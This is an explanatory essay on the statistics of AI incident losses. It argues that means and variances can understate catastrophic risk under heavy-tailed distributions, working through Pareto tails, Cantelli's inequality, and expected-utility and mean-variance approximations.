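# Do averages and variances of AI incident losses understate catastrophic risk?

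## What do a mean and a variance say about losses, and what is a heavy tail?

Risk managers often summarize a set of losses with two numbers, the mean and the variance. The mean is the average loss. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures the spread in dollars. These numbers describe many everyday quantities, such as people's heights, fairly well. They describe losses much less well when a few are far larger than the rest, which may be true of losses from artificial intelligence.

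The losses here come from AI incidents, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines as events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) builds the OECD's definition of an incident into a reporting form.

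Perset and colleagues also include misuse, where the system may work as intended but a person uses it to cause harm, for instance by using facial recognition built for security to watch people without their consent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, likewise list malicious use alongside malfunctions and systemic risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), however, deals only with accidents, because those who cause harm cannot insure themselves for their own intentional attacks. So an average over liability claims and an average over news reports may describe quite different sets of events.

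### Ten invented losses

Suppose a company logs ten AI incidents in a year. Nine cost, in thousands of dollars, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 70 and 90. Their mean is $40,000 and their standard deviation is about $24,500 (a variance of 600, in squared thousands of dollars). The tenth incident costs $10.04 million. Including it multiplies the mean by 26, to $1.04 million, and the variance by 15,000, to about 9 million, which raises the standard deviation to $3 million.

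The new mean is far from all ten losses. Nine are less than a tenth of it, and the other is nearly ten times as large. The standard deviation is also misleading, though less obviously. The big loss lies three standard deviations above the mean, which sounds unusual but hardly alarming. It would still lie three standard deviations above the mean if it were $10 billion, because a larger outlier raises both the mean and the standard deviation. In any record of n losses, none can lie more than √(n−1) standard deviations above the record's own mean, and for ten losses that limit is three.

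The example concerns severity, the size of the loss from one incident. Frequency, the number of incidents in a period, is a separate matter, and risk depends on both: the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an explainer on its incident definitions, describes risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. The two can move in opposite directions. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report an index on which incidents involving the most capable AI systems roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350 percent a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by some 80 percent. Yet the worst single losses seem to be growing, from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot made up in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit over false statements in Google's AI search, which allegedly cost a solar company tens of millions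 of dollars in contracts. (The index comes from a company that insures AI risk, and Trout and colleagues themselves call its data too noisy for strong conclusions.)

Less frequent incidents do not necessarily make annual losses less risky. If incidents arrive independently at a steady rate, halving that rate and doubling the loss from each incident leaves the mean annual loss unchanged but doubles its variance.

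### The record and the process behind it

The figures above are calculated from a sample of ten entries. The process that produced these losses could have produced others, and its true mean and variance are averages over every loss it could produce, weighted by probability. The true mean may be infinite, even though a sample mean is always finite because it is a finite sum of finite losses divided by their number.

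Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains what an infinite mean implies in practice. If we average each of many records from such a process, most of the averages may look modest, but occasionally one will be huge, with no limit on its size. Any single average is then a poor guide to the next record. Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that finite figures in a sample cannot rule out infinite true values, because sample figures need not converge as the record grows.

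### Exceedance probabilities and the Pareto distribution

The exceedance probability, P(X > x), is the probability that a loss X is greater than some amount x. Setting this probability to 1/N and solving for x gives the 1-in-N loss, known in finance as value at risk. The tail of a distribution is the range where x is large and the exceedance probability is small.

The simplest model with a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. Above a minimum loss x_m,

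P(X > x) = (x_m / x)^α.

The power α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. (Newman's α is the exponent of the density, which is larger by one.) Doubling x divides the probability of a loss larger than x by 2^α, whether x goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion.

The mean of a positive loss equals the area under its exceedance curve. For a Pareto curve, that area is αx_m/(α−1) when α is above 1. When α is 1 or less, the curve falls so slowly that the area is infinite. The variance depends on squared losses, which give the tail more weight, so it is finite only when α is above 2. It then equals αx_m²/((α−1)²(α−2)). In general, the nth moment (the average of the nth power of the loss) is finite only when α exceeds n.

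The table below assumes a minimum loss of $10,000. Its last column gives the expected shortfall, which is the average loss across a chosen share of the worst cases, here the worst one in 1,000.

| Tail index α | Mean | Standard deviation | 1-in-1,000 loss | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $15,000 | $8,700 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| 1.5 | $30,000 | infinite | $1 million | $3 million |
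| 0.75 | infinite | infinite | $100 million | infinite |

The 1-in-1,000 loss stays finite in every row, even where the mean does not.

Even when the mean is finite, a typical loss can be well below it. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reports that 92 percent of observations fall below the true mean under the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the incidents cause four fifths of the damage. An exact Pareto distribution with that split, which has α near 1.16, gives about 90 percent. A short record will often lack the rare, large losses that raise the mean.

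No real loss is infinite, because there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang accept this objection to infinite-mean models, but answer that such models often fit real losses better over the range that matters, and that capping the losses can give varying or even misleading results. In the last row of the table, for example, a cap makes the mean finite, but its value depends mostly on where the cap is set. The mean is about $680,000 if losses are capped at $1 billion, and about $4 million if they are capped at $1 trillion. Only one incident in 5,600 would exceed $1 billion without a cap, so a few hundred incidents would hardly be enough to distinguish the two cases.

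### Four tails compared

Many loss distributions don't have this problem. Suppose a record is good enough to establish that half of all losses exceed about $150,000 and one in a hundred exceeds $1 million. Four standard distributions can match both facts exactly but differ in the probability of losses above $1 million.

| Distribution | Chance of a loss above $2 million | Chance of a loss above $10 million |
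|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 4.9 million | about 1 in 10^160 |
| Exponential | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10^20 |
| Lognormal | 1 in 1,350 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| Pareto (α ≈ 2.07) | 1 in 420 | 1 in 11,600 |

The normal distribution, or bell curve, is a poor model of incident costs because a third of its "losses" here would be negative. Under the exponential distribution, the probability that a loss exceeds a given size falls by a factor of 100 with each additional million dollars. Under the Pareto distribution, that probability falls by a factor of about 4.2 each time the size doubles.

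A loss is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. All the moments of a lognormal are finite, whatever its parameters. Each doubling of the loss cuts the probability of exceeding it by more than the last doubling did, but the change can be so gradual that a stretch of the tail looks like a Pareto. *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, a 2007 survey of 24 data sets, reports that the two are extremely hard to tell apart and that probably no test could do it without an extremely large data set. Many textbooks call both tails heavy, meaning only that they fall more slowly than an exponential. In a narrower sense, a tail is heavy only if P(X > x) falls like a power of x. This is the useful sense for asking whether a mean and a variance exist, and the lognormal does not have a heavy tail by this definition.

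### Stable laws and extreme-value laws

Stable distributions often come up in discussions of enormous losses. A distribution is stable if adding independent draws from it gives the same distribution again, apart from a shift and a change of scale. The normal distribution is stable, with α = 2. Every other stable distribution has an α below 2, a power-law tail and an infinite variance, and its mean is infinite or undefined when α is 1 or less. Chen and Wang note that stable distributions are the only possible limits for rescaled sums of many independent draws from one distribution. If single incidents have a finite variance, their rescaled total approaches the normal distribution, which is the central limit theorem. If they have a Pareto tail with α below 2, the rescaled total approaches a stable distribution with the same α, so its variance is also infinite. Some writers call these non-normal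 distributions "stable Pareto".

Extreme-value distributions describe the largest loss in a long record. If the maximum of many independent losses, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a non-trivial distribution as the record grows, that distribution is one of three types. Losses with a power-law tail lead to the Fréchet type, which has the same α. Some losses with a fixed upper limit lead to the Weibull type, which also has an upper limit. Normal, exponential and lognormal losses lead to the Gumbel type, whose upper tail falls off exponentially and whose mean and variance are finite. An extreme-value distribution therefore need not have a heavy tail, and readers need to know which type was fitted to judge what the model implies about catastrophic losses.

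The generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), a close relative of the Pareto, describes the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold. Its shape parameter ξ is positive for a power-law tail, where ξ = 1/α, zero for an exponential tail and negative for a bounded one. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use the GPD to train trading strategies against rare market moves. Their formula for expected shortfall is valid only when ξ is below 1. They fit the distribution using a mean and a variance, which requires ξ below 1/2. For a power-law tail, these limits are the same as the Pareto conditions, α above 1 and α above 2.

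### Expected utility and risk aversion

Whether a summary is good enough also depends on how it will be used. In the standard theory of choice under risk, each outcome has a utility, a number that represents how good it is for the person choosing. An option's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and the theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

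A risk-averse person prefers a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss. Utility theory represents this preference with a concave utility function, a curve that bends downward, so that each further dollar lost reduces utility by more than the one before. Suppose a firm worth $10 million, whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth, faces a 10 percent chance of losing $9 million. Its average loss is $900,000, but it would pay up to $2.06 million to avoid the gamble.

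Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in 1738 for the St Petersburg lottery, which pays 2^n dollars with probability 1/2^n. Each possible prize adds one dollar to the mean payoff, so the mean is infinite. But Chen and Wang remark that few people would pay more than $20 to play. With logarithmic utility, the lottery is worth the same as a sure $4, ignoring the player's other wealth. Chen and Wang add that it is easy to design a lottery whose expected logarithmic utility is infinite.

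Bernoulli's remedy for large gains, a concave utility function, does not work for large losses. Any increasing concave utility must fall at least in proportion to the loss once losses are large, so an infinite mean loss makes expected utility minus infinity. Only a cap on the loss prevents this. Bankruptcy caps a firm's losses, but not those of the people it has harmed.

### Three questions about two numbers

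"Do the mean and variance mislead?" can therefore mean several things, which need separate answers. One question is whether someone who compares two AI systems by mean and variance alone would choose the one with the higher expected utility. Even if they would, the mean and variance might not show how large rare losses can be. A mean of $1.04 million and a standard deviation of $3 million don't determine the probability of a $100 million loss, let alone a catastrophic one. There is no agreed threshold for a catastrophic loss. Trout and colleagues follow insurers in starting at hundreds of millions of dollars, and they reserve "societal-scale" for losses above $50 billion. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

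A heavy tail makes the mean and variance of losses hard to estimate even from perfect records, and the records of AI incidents are far from perfect. The form that Perset and colleagues propose requires a grade of severity but leaves the amount of harm optional, and Trout and colleagues know of few if any public databases that give exact dollar costs.

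## Can losses with the same mean and variance carry different catastrophic risk?

Even if we knew the true mean and variance of AI incident losses exactly, we would not know how large the rare losses are. Suppose incidents cost $1 million on average, with a standard deviation of about $894,000. The losses could follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2.5 and a minimum of $600,000, or each loss could be either $106,000 or $1.89 million with equal probability. In the second case, no incident would ever cost $2 million.

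### Four tails with one mean and one variance

With losses in millions of dollars, the Pareto distribution has a mean of 2.5 × 0.6 / 1.5 = 1 and a variance of 2.5 × 0.6² / (1.5² × 0.5) = 0.8, so its standard deviation is 0.894. The probability of a loss above x is (0.6/x)^2.5, and setting this equal to 1/N gives a 1-in-N loss of 0.6 × N^0.4. For a normal distribution, the 1-in-N loss is the mean plus a number of standard deviations that depends only on N, which is 3.09 when N is 1,000.

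The table adds a lognormal distribution and a gamma distribution (a skewed distribution whose tail falls off exponentially). All four have the same mean and variance, and the losses are in millions of dollars.

| Distribution | 1-in-20 loss | 1-in-100 loss | 1-in-1,000 loss | 1-in-a-million loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.47 | 3.08 | 3.76 | 5.25 |
| Gamma | 2.77 | 4.12 | 6.03 | 11.7 |
| Lognormal | 2.63 | 4.44 | 7.97 | 28.5 |
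| Pareto (α = 2.5) | 1.99 | 3.79 | 9.51 | 151 |

Of the four distributions, the Pareto has the smallest 1-in-20 loss and by far the largest 1-in-a-million loss. Someone who mistook Pareto losses for normal ones would estimate the 1-in-20 loss about a quarter too high and the 1-in-1,000 loss 60 percent too low. The two distributions have the same loss at about the 1-in-48 level, $2.8 million or two standard deviations above the mean, and the gap between them widens for rarer losses. The chance of a loss above $5 million is 1 in 200 under the Pareto and 1 in 258,000 under the normal.

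The normal distribution again makes some losses negative (13 percent here). The gamma and the lognormal do not, but both overstate the Pareto's 1-in-20 and 1-in-100 losses and understate the rarer ones. At one in a million, the lognormal is too low by a factor of 5 and the gamma by a factor of 13.

### Why the error changes sign

If a few huge losses account for most of a fixed variance, the rest have to lie close together. In the Pareto example, the worst 1 percent of losses contribute 75 percent of the variance, and the worst 1 in 1,000 contribute more than half. In a normal distribution, the worst 1 percent contribute about 7 percent. Half of all losses in the Pareto example lie between $600,000 and $792,000. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* uses the word "shoulders" for the intermediate outcomes that become less likely as the tails grow fatter.

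The point at which the Pareto becomes riskier than the normal depends on the measure of risk. The Pareto's 1-in-20 loss is smaller than the normal's, but its expected shortfall at that level, the average of the worst 5 percent of losses, is larger, at $3.3 million against $2.8 million. The two distributions have equal expected shortfall at about the 1-in-11 level.

Whether a heavy tail raises the 1-in-100 loss also depends on how heavy the tail is. In *Risk measures with non-Gaussian fluctuations*, Bormetti, Cisana and colleagues compare the normal with Student-t distributions, which are bell-shaped but have power-law tails. With the standard deviation held fixed, a Student-t has a larger 1-in-100 loss than the normal only if its tail index is above about 2.44. Below that, the tail is heavier but the 1-in-100 loss is smaller than the normal's. As the index falls towards 2, extremely rare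 events account for more of the same variance, which leaves less for moderately rare ones. A small 1-in-100 loss is therefore poor evidence that the tail is light.

Bormetti and colleagues also looked at 1,000 daily returns on shares in Autostrade, an Italian motorway company. The normal distribution overstated the 1-in-20 daily loss (2.15 percent, against an actual 1.81 percent) and understated the 1-in-100 loss (3.09 percent, against an actual 3.52 percent). This crossover does not occur in all real data. For the Mib30, an Italian share index, the normal distribution understated the loss at both levels.

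Models that closely agree on moderately rare losses can still differ widely on rarer ones. Liu, Vanduffel and Bernard (2026), in *Robust distortion riskmetrics over Bregman–Wasserstein balls and their intersections*, gave eight models of an insurance portfolio's losses the same mean (11.11) and standard deviation (4.10). The models' 1-in-20 losses all lie between 18.1 and 18.8, but their 1-in-1,000 losses range from 24.0 to 44.3. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a 1-in-1,000 loss of 23.8, just below the lowest of the eight. The differences are smaller than in the $1 million example, partly because the heaviest tail among the eight has an index of 4.4.

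### How much a finite variance rules out

A finite variance does limit the tail, whatever the shape of the distribution. Cantelli's inequality states that the chance of a loss k or more standard deviations above the mean is at most

1 / (1 + k²).

To prove the bound, let Y be the loss minus its mean, and let t be kσ, where σ is the standard deviation. Whenever Y is at least t, (Y + c)² is at least (t + c)² for any positive c. The average of (Y + c)² is σ² + c². By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a level m is at most its average divided by m. The probability that Y reaches t is therefore at most (σ² + c²)/(t + c)². Choosing c = σ²/t minimizes this bound and gives σ²/(σ² + t²), which is 1/(1 + k²).

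Setting the limit equal to 1/N gives k = √(N − 1), so a 1-in-N loss can be at most √(N − 1) standard deviations above the mean. The same limit applies to the largest loss in a record of n incidents, with n in place of N, because the record is a distribution in which each loss has probability 1/n. In the $1 million example, the 1-in-1,000 loss can be at most $1 million + $0.894 million × √999, or about $29.3 million.

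This limit is the tightest possible without knowing more about the losses. Zhao, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information*, give the distribution that reaches it, which has only two possible outcomes. Here, 999 incidents in 1,000 would cost $972,000 and the other would cost $29.3 million. If the large loss were slightly rarer, the 1-in-1,000 loss would drop to about $972,000. A mean and a variance thus place the 1-in-1,000 loss between just under $1 million and $29.3 million, and the Pareto's $9.5 million is well inside that range.

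Real losses rarely take just two values. Zhao and colleagues also derive a tighter limit for distributions with a single peak, which include all four in the first table.

| Loss | Limit for any shape | Limit with a single peak | Any-shape limit compared with the normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-20 | $4.9 million | $3.5 million | 2.7 times as far from the mean |
| 1-in-100 | $9.9 million | $6.9 million | 4.3 times |
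| 1-in-1,000 | $29.3 million | $19.8 million | 10 times |
| 1-in-a-million | $895 million | $597 million | 210 times |

The limit falls further if the distribution is also symmetric, but that assumption is hard to defend here because incident costs are not matched by equal gains.

The last column matters for anyone who hopes to correct a normal estimate with a safety factor. *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (Barrieu and Scandolo, 2013) describes a rule in the Basel framework for bank capital that multiplied a bank's average 1-in-100 loss by a factor of 3 to 4. It recounts Gerhard Stahl's 1997 justification that, for losses between 1 in 20 and 1 in 100, an upper limit based only on the mean and variance is broadly 3 to 4 times the normal figure, so the multiplier roughly covers the worst case. The same multiplier would be far too small for a 1-in-1,000 loss or a rarer one.

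Expected shortfall gets no separate allowance. As Barrieu and Scandolo note, its sharp limit is the same as the limit for the 1-in-N loss. The average of the worst 1 in 1,000 losses therefore cannot exceed $29.3 million either. (For the Pareto it is $15.8 million.)

### Reading standard deviations as if losses were normal

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, explained a hedge fund's losses by saying that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) quotes this alongside a commentator's joke that such things were supposed to happen once in 100,000 years. Under a normal distribution, a 25-standard-deviation loss is far rarer than that, with a probability of about 3 in 10^138 on any day. By Cantelli's inequality, another distribution with the same mean and variance could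 give it a probability of up to 1 in 626, or about once every two and a half years of trading.

The bank may also have used too small a standard deviation, particularly if markets had just become more volatile, so the shape of the tail may not have been its only mistake. Either way, calling a loss a 25-standard-deviation event does not show that it was nearly impossible.

The same holds for AI incidents. In the $1 million example, a $100 million loss lies about 111 standard deviations above the mean. Its chance is effectively zero under the normal distribution and 1 in 359,000 under the Pareto. Cantelli's inequality limits it to 1 in 12,000 for any distribution with the same mean and variance. In a million incidents, the expected number of such losses is therefore effectively zero under the normal distribution, about three under the Pareto, and at most 82 under Cantelli's limit.

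### When the variance is infinite

Cantelli's inequality limits the size of rare losses only when the variance is finite. A Pareto distribution with the same $1 million mean, a tail index of 1.5 and a minimum loss of $333,000 has infinite variance. Its 1-in-1,000 loss is $33 million, somewhat above the limit in the earlier example. Its 1-in-a-million loss is $3.3 billion, nearly four times the corresponding limit.

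A finite mean still limits how large a loss can be at a given probability, by Markov's inequality. If losses are never negative and average $1 million, the 1-in-1,000 loss cannot exceed $1 billion. This limit is very weak, and it also disappears if the mean is infinite.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the failure with a Student-t distribution whose tail index is 1. Its 1-in-100 value is 31.8, whereas the limit for distributions with a standard deviation of 1 is 9.95. The size of the gap means little, because this distribution has no finite standard deviation to match and its scale is arbitrary. But no such limit applies to it at any scale.

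If losses have infinite variance, reporting it accurately would hardly understate the danger, though it wouldn't show the scale. In practice, the report would give a finite variance calculated from a sample, and small samples add their own errors. Applying Cantelli's inequality to that figure limits the share of recorded losses that can be far above their average, but not the probability of such losses in the future.

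### When "understates" is the right word

A correct mean and a correct finite variance do not determine how likely extreme losses are. Someone who relies on them understates catastrophic risk by assuming too thin a tail. Too much caution can also overstate the risk. In the Pareto example, using Cantelli's limit as the estimate would put the 1-in-1,000 loss at three times its true size.

If the reader knows the family of distributions, the mean and variance may be enough to determine the catastrophic risk. For a Pareto distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the tail index is α = 1 + √(1 + μ²/σ²). A mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.894 give an index of 2.5, and the mean and index together determine the minimum loss and the whole tail. But the formula gives an index above 2 for any finite inputs, so it can't be used to detect an infinite variance.

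Baruník, Sárkány and Janásek (2025), in *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution*, make the general point about investments. Mean and variance are enough when every option's returns have one known shape, merely shifted or stretched, as with the normal distribution. Outside such cases, they do not identify how bad the worst outcomes are. (Whether they still rank the options correctly depends on the decision-maker's utility.)

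If the true tail is heavier than the normal's, a reader who assumes a normal distribution will understate every loss beyond some level of rarity. A power-law tail is always heavier than the normal's, but other kinds of tail can be too. The gamma in the first table has an exponential tail, and its 1-in-a-million loss is more than twice the normal's.

Some losses have a lighter tail than the normal distribution. The coin flip's loss never exceeds $1.89 million, so the normal overstates all its rare losses. Of the eight models that Liu and colleagues compare, a Weibull distribution has the lightest tail. This Weibull has no upper limit, unlike the extreme-value type. Its 1-in-1,000 loss is slightly larger than the normal's, but its 1-in-a-million loss is slightly smaller, at 30.3 compared with 30.6.

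Which of these losses matters depends on how often incidents occur. A company with ten incidents a year can expect a 1-in-1,000 loss about once a century, so an estimate based on a normal distribution may look cautious for decades. An industry with 10,000 incidents a year can expect ten such losses annually, so it will learn much sooner whether the estimate is too low.

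## When are a mean and a variance enough for a risk-averse decision-maker?

A mean and a variance reveal little about rare losses, but they may still be enough to choose well between two AI systems. The decision-maker only needs to know which system has the higher expected utility, and sometimes other features of the loss distribution don't change which one that is.

A firm that starts with wealth w and loses L ends with wealth X = w − L, and its utility depends on X. The mean of X, μ, is w minus the mean loss, and its variance, σ², equals the variance of the loss. The firm can rank options exactly using only μ and σ² if its utility function is a parabola, or if every option has a distribution of the same shape. Otherwise, economists rely on an approximation that is accurate when the possible losses are small compared with wealth.

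### Quadratic utility

Suppose U(X) = 2aX − X² for some constant a. Since the average of X² is μ² + σ²,

E[U] = 2aμ − μ² − σ².

The formula does not depend on the shape of the distribution, so it applies to Pareto losses as well as normal ones, as long as the variance is finite.

A quadratic utility function peaks at X = a, so a person with this utility would prefer a to any larger amount. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, point out that a coherent analysis must therefore exclude every option that might pay more than a, though high payoffs may be what interests the decision-maker most. This defect matters less for pure losses. A firm worth $10 million that can only lose money never ends up with more than $10 million, so the problem doesn't arise if a is above that amount.

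Quadratic utility also makes people less cautious as they get poorer, which is a worse problem for catastrophic risk. The usual measure of caution about small gambles is absolute risk aversion, −U''/U', which here equals 1/(a − X). If a is $20 million, a firm worth $10 million with quadratic utility is as cautious by this measure as an equally wealthy firm with logarithmic utility. Either would pay about $500 to avoid a coin flip that wins or loses $100,000. If each had only $1 million left, the firm with logarithmic utility would pay about $5,000 and the firm with quadratic utility about $260.

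The two firms would also pay different amounts to avoid a large loss. If each has $10 million, the quadratic firm would pay only $1.23 million to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing $9 million, while the logarithmic firm would pay $2.06 million.

### Borch's paradox

Unless the options are restricted, mean and variance always suffice only for quadratic utility. The insurance theorist Karl Borch attacked mean-variance analysis in 1969 by constructing pairs of gambles that nobody could consider equally good. Johnstone and Lindley illustrate the argument with two lottery tickets, each with two equally likely payoffs. The first pays 25 or −5, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 225. The second pays 45 or −5, with a mean of 20 and a variance of 625.

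Suppose one lottery ticket has an even chance of losing 5 or winning 45, and another has an even chance of losing 5 or winning 25. The first is obviously better, because it pays the same when it loses and more when it wins. But an investor who looked only at means and variances might plausibly rate them equally. The first has a mean of 20 and a variance of 625, the second has a mean of 10 and a variance of 225, and the extra variance could cancel out the extra mean. Borch could build such a pair for any two combinations that differ in both mean and variance, and concluded that mean-variance analysis "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice".

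David Baron replied in 1977 that the investor's indifference must come from a quadratic utility function, and that one of the payoffs must lie beyond its peak. Setting the two tickets' expected utilities equal gives 20a − 325 = 40a − 1,025, so the peak is at a = 35. The winning payoffs of 25 and 45 are equally far from the peak, on opposite sides, so they have the same utility. Excluding payoffs above the peak removes the paradox, and Johnstone and Lindley accept Baron's answer. Borch had shown only that nobody can sensibly be indifferent between *all* options with two given pairs of means and variances, which is a weaker result than he claimed.

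A decision-maker who compares losses by mean and variance can still easily choose the worse option. Suppose a company ranks systems by their mean cost plus twice the variance, in millions of dollars, and prefers the lowest score. One system always costs $1 million. Another costs $1 million with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, for a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.09. Their scores are 1 and 1.08, so the company chooses the first, although the second never costs more. Economists call this a violation of first-order stochastic dominance, and *Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance* notes that people do not commonly make such choices. Haim Levy and Marshall Sarnat proposed discarding dominated options before comparing means and variances.

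### Options with the same shape

Mean and variance also suffice for other utility functions if the options differ only in location and scale. Write each option as X = μ + σZ, where Z has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and the same distribution for every option. Then E[U(μ + σZ)] depends only on μ and σ. For a given mean, a larger σ spreads outcomes further from the mean, which every risk-averse person dislikes. The derivative of expected utility with respect to σ is E[Z·U'(μ + σZ)], which is negative because a concave U is steeper where Z is lower.

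If outcomes are normally distributed and utility is exponential, U(X) = 1 − exp(−κX), the option with the highest μ − κσ²/2 has the highest expected utility.

Z can also be heavy-tailed, for instance a Student-t with a tail index of 3, and mean and variance will still rank the options correctly for any risk-averse person whose expected utility is finite. Exponential utility fails this condition because the penalty for large losses grows faster than their probability shrinks, which gives every option an expected utility of minus infinity.

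For a mean and a variance to be enough for an investor who can mix several assets, the returns on every mix must also have the same shape of distribution. Gary Chamberlain worked out in 1983 which joint distributions of returns have this property. The leading examples are elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal probability density are ellipses, or ellipsoids in higher dimensions. Elliptical distributions rule out skewness but allow fat tails, as in the multivariate Student-t. Whelan (2026), in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, incorrectly states that they rule out both.

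Researchers disagree about whether skewness is an obstacle. Frank Schuhmacher, Hendrik Kohrs and Benjamin Auer argued in 2021 that mean-variance selection can be justified for some skewed returns. In the simplest case, an investor can only choose how much cash to put into one skewed asset, so every choice gives a return distribution of the same shape at a different scale.

AI losses are one-sided and probably skewed, so the symmetric case is of limited use, but a mean and a variance can also rank some skewed losses correctly. Suppose two systems have Pareto losses with the same mean but different tail indices α, both above 2. The largest fraction p of losses accounts for p^(1−1/α) of the total, which is larger when α is smaller, for any p between 0 and 1. The system with the smaller α, and so the heavier tail, is therefore worse for every risk-averse decision-maker (again, if expected utility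 is finite). It also has the larger variance.

The ranking is much less safe when the shapes differ. Consider a firm with $10 million and logarithmic utility, choosing between two systems that each lose $1 million on average:

| | Possible losses | Variance (squared $ millions) | What the firm would pay to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | nothing or $2 million, with equal probability | 1.00 | $1.06 million |
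| System B | $910,000, or $9.9 million with probability 1 in 100 | 0.80 | $1.31 million |

The firm should choose System A, even though System B has the smaller variance, because B has a 1-in-100 chance of leaving the firm with $100,000.

Different shapes often arise when a loss depends on an outside event, such as the outcome of a lawsuit or a regulatory or political shift, which Johnstone and Lindley mention. Suppose a system's annual losses are normal with a mean of $1 million and a standard deviation of $100,000 unless the company loses a lawsuit, which has a 1 percent chance. If it loses, they are normal with a mean of $5 million and a standard deviation of $500,000. The combined distribution is not normal, even though each part is. With exponential utility and κ equal to 1 per million dollars, the company would pay up to $1.48 million to avoid these losses. The normal formula, applied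 to the combined mean and variance, gives $1.13 million.

Baron and the economist John Chipman responded to mixtures like this by arguing that a risk-averse investor who can hold some of each asset will always prefer that to a lottery that assigns one of them, so the investor never needs to choose the lottery. This argument works for divisible assets, but a company facing an uncertain lawsuit can't choose to hold 99 percent of a victory and 1 percent of a defeat instead.

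### An approximation for small risks

Either quadratic utility or normally distributed returns would be sufficient to justify choosing by mean and variance. In *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility* (2014), Harry Markowitz, who founded modern portfolio theory in the 1950s, calls it a common mistake to treat these conditions as necessary. His case requires that a careful choice based on mean and variance come close to maximizing expected utility for many risk-averse people.

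The argument starts from a Taylor series, which approximates a smooth function near a point by a polynomial. Near the mean,

U(X) ≈ U(μ) + U'(μ)(X − μ) + ½U''(μ)(X − μ)².

Taking averages removes the middle term, because X − μ averages zero, and leaves

E[U] ≈ U(μ) + ½U''(μ)σ².

For logarithmic utility, the mean-variance approximation to expected utility is ln μ − σ²/(2μ²), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the firm's final wealth. The approximation is very close for a firm with $10 million and a 10 percent chance of losing $1 million. It implies that the firm would pay up to $104,500 to avoid the risk, and the exact amount is $104,800. If the possible loss is $9 million, the approximation gives $1.29 million, but the exact amount is $2.06 million.

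The first term the formula leaves out is U'''(μ)/6 times the average of (X − μ)³. For logarithmic utility, U''' is positive, and a rare large loss makes that average negative, so leaving the term out understates the risk. Including it raises the estimate for the $9 million loss to $1.49 million, which is still more than a quarter below the true amount.

One can also expand around zero return instead of the mean return. With R for the proportional change in wealth, logarithmic utility is then ln(1 + R) ≈ R − R²/2. Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, reports that the version centered on the mean is usually better, but the one centered on zero makes it easier to see where the method breaks down:

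| Change in wealth | R | ln(1 + R) | R − R²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% loss | −0.99 | −4.61 | −1.48 |
| 90% loss | −0.9 | −2.30 | −1.31 |
| 50% loss | −0.5 | −0.69 | −0.63 |
| 30% loss | −0.3 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| 30% gain | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 3,000% gain | 30 | 3.43 | −420 |

The last row explains a dispute from 1976, when Otto Loistl published a highly critical article on the approximation. Markowitz answers that Loistl entered a 30 percent gain or loss as R = ±30 instead of ±0.3. R = 30 means a gain of thirty times the investor's wealth, and the approximation is absurd there. Markowitz is right about the units, but the top rows use the correct units and still show a real failure for near-total losses. As R approaches −1, logarithmic utility falls without limit, while the parabola falls only to −1.5.

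Markowitz requires that the distribution not be "too spread out". Paul Samuelson made this precise in 1970 by asking what happens as a risk shrinks. Suppose X = μ + hZ, where Z has a fixed distribution with mean 0 and finite higher moments. The variance term in the Taylor series is then proportional to h², and the first omitted term to h³. Halving h halves the omitted term relative to the variance term, and as h approaches zero, a choice based on mean and variance approaches the best choice. The theorem doesn't specify how small h must be in a given case.

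For investments, h often shrinks when the period gets shorter, because prices tend to move less in a month than in a year. But a shorter period makes a rare disaster less likely without making it less costly. If the firm's 10 percent annual chance of losing $9 million becomes a 1-in-120 monthly chance, the firm would pay $190,000 a month to avoid the risk, while the approximation gives $109,000. That is 43 percent too low, compared with 37 percent for the year. Samuelson's result therefore gives little reassurance about such losses, however often a company reviews them.

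### Tests on investment returns

How well the approximation works for ordinary investments is an empirical question. Haim Levy and Markowitz tested it in 1979 on the annual returns of 149 investment companies, treating each company's historical returns as the full distribution an investor faced. For each one they calculated the true average utility and a mean-variance approximation to it, and then the correlation between the two across the companies. They also tested 97 individual stocks. Markowitz gives these correlations:

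| Utility function | Returns | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 149 investment companies, annual | 0.997 |
| Logarithmic | 97 single stocks, annual | 0.880 |
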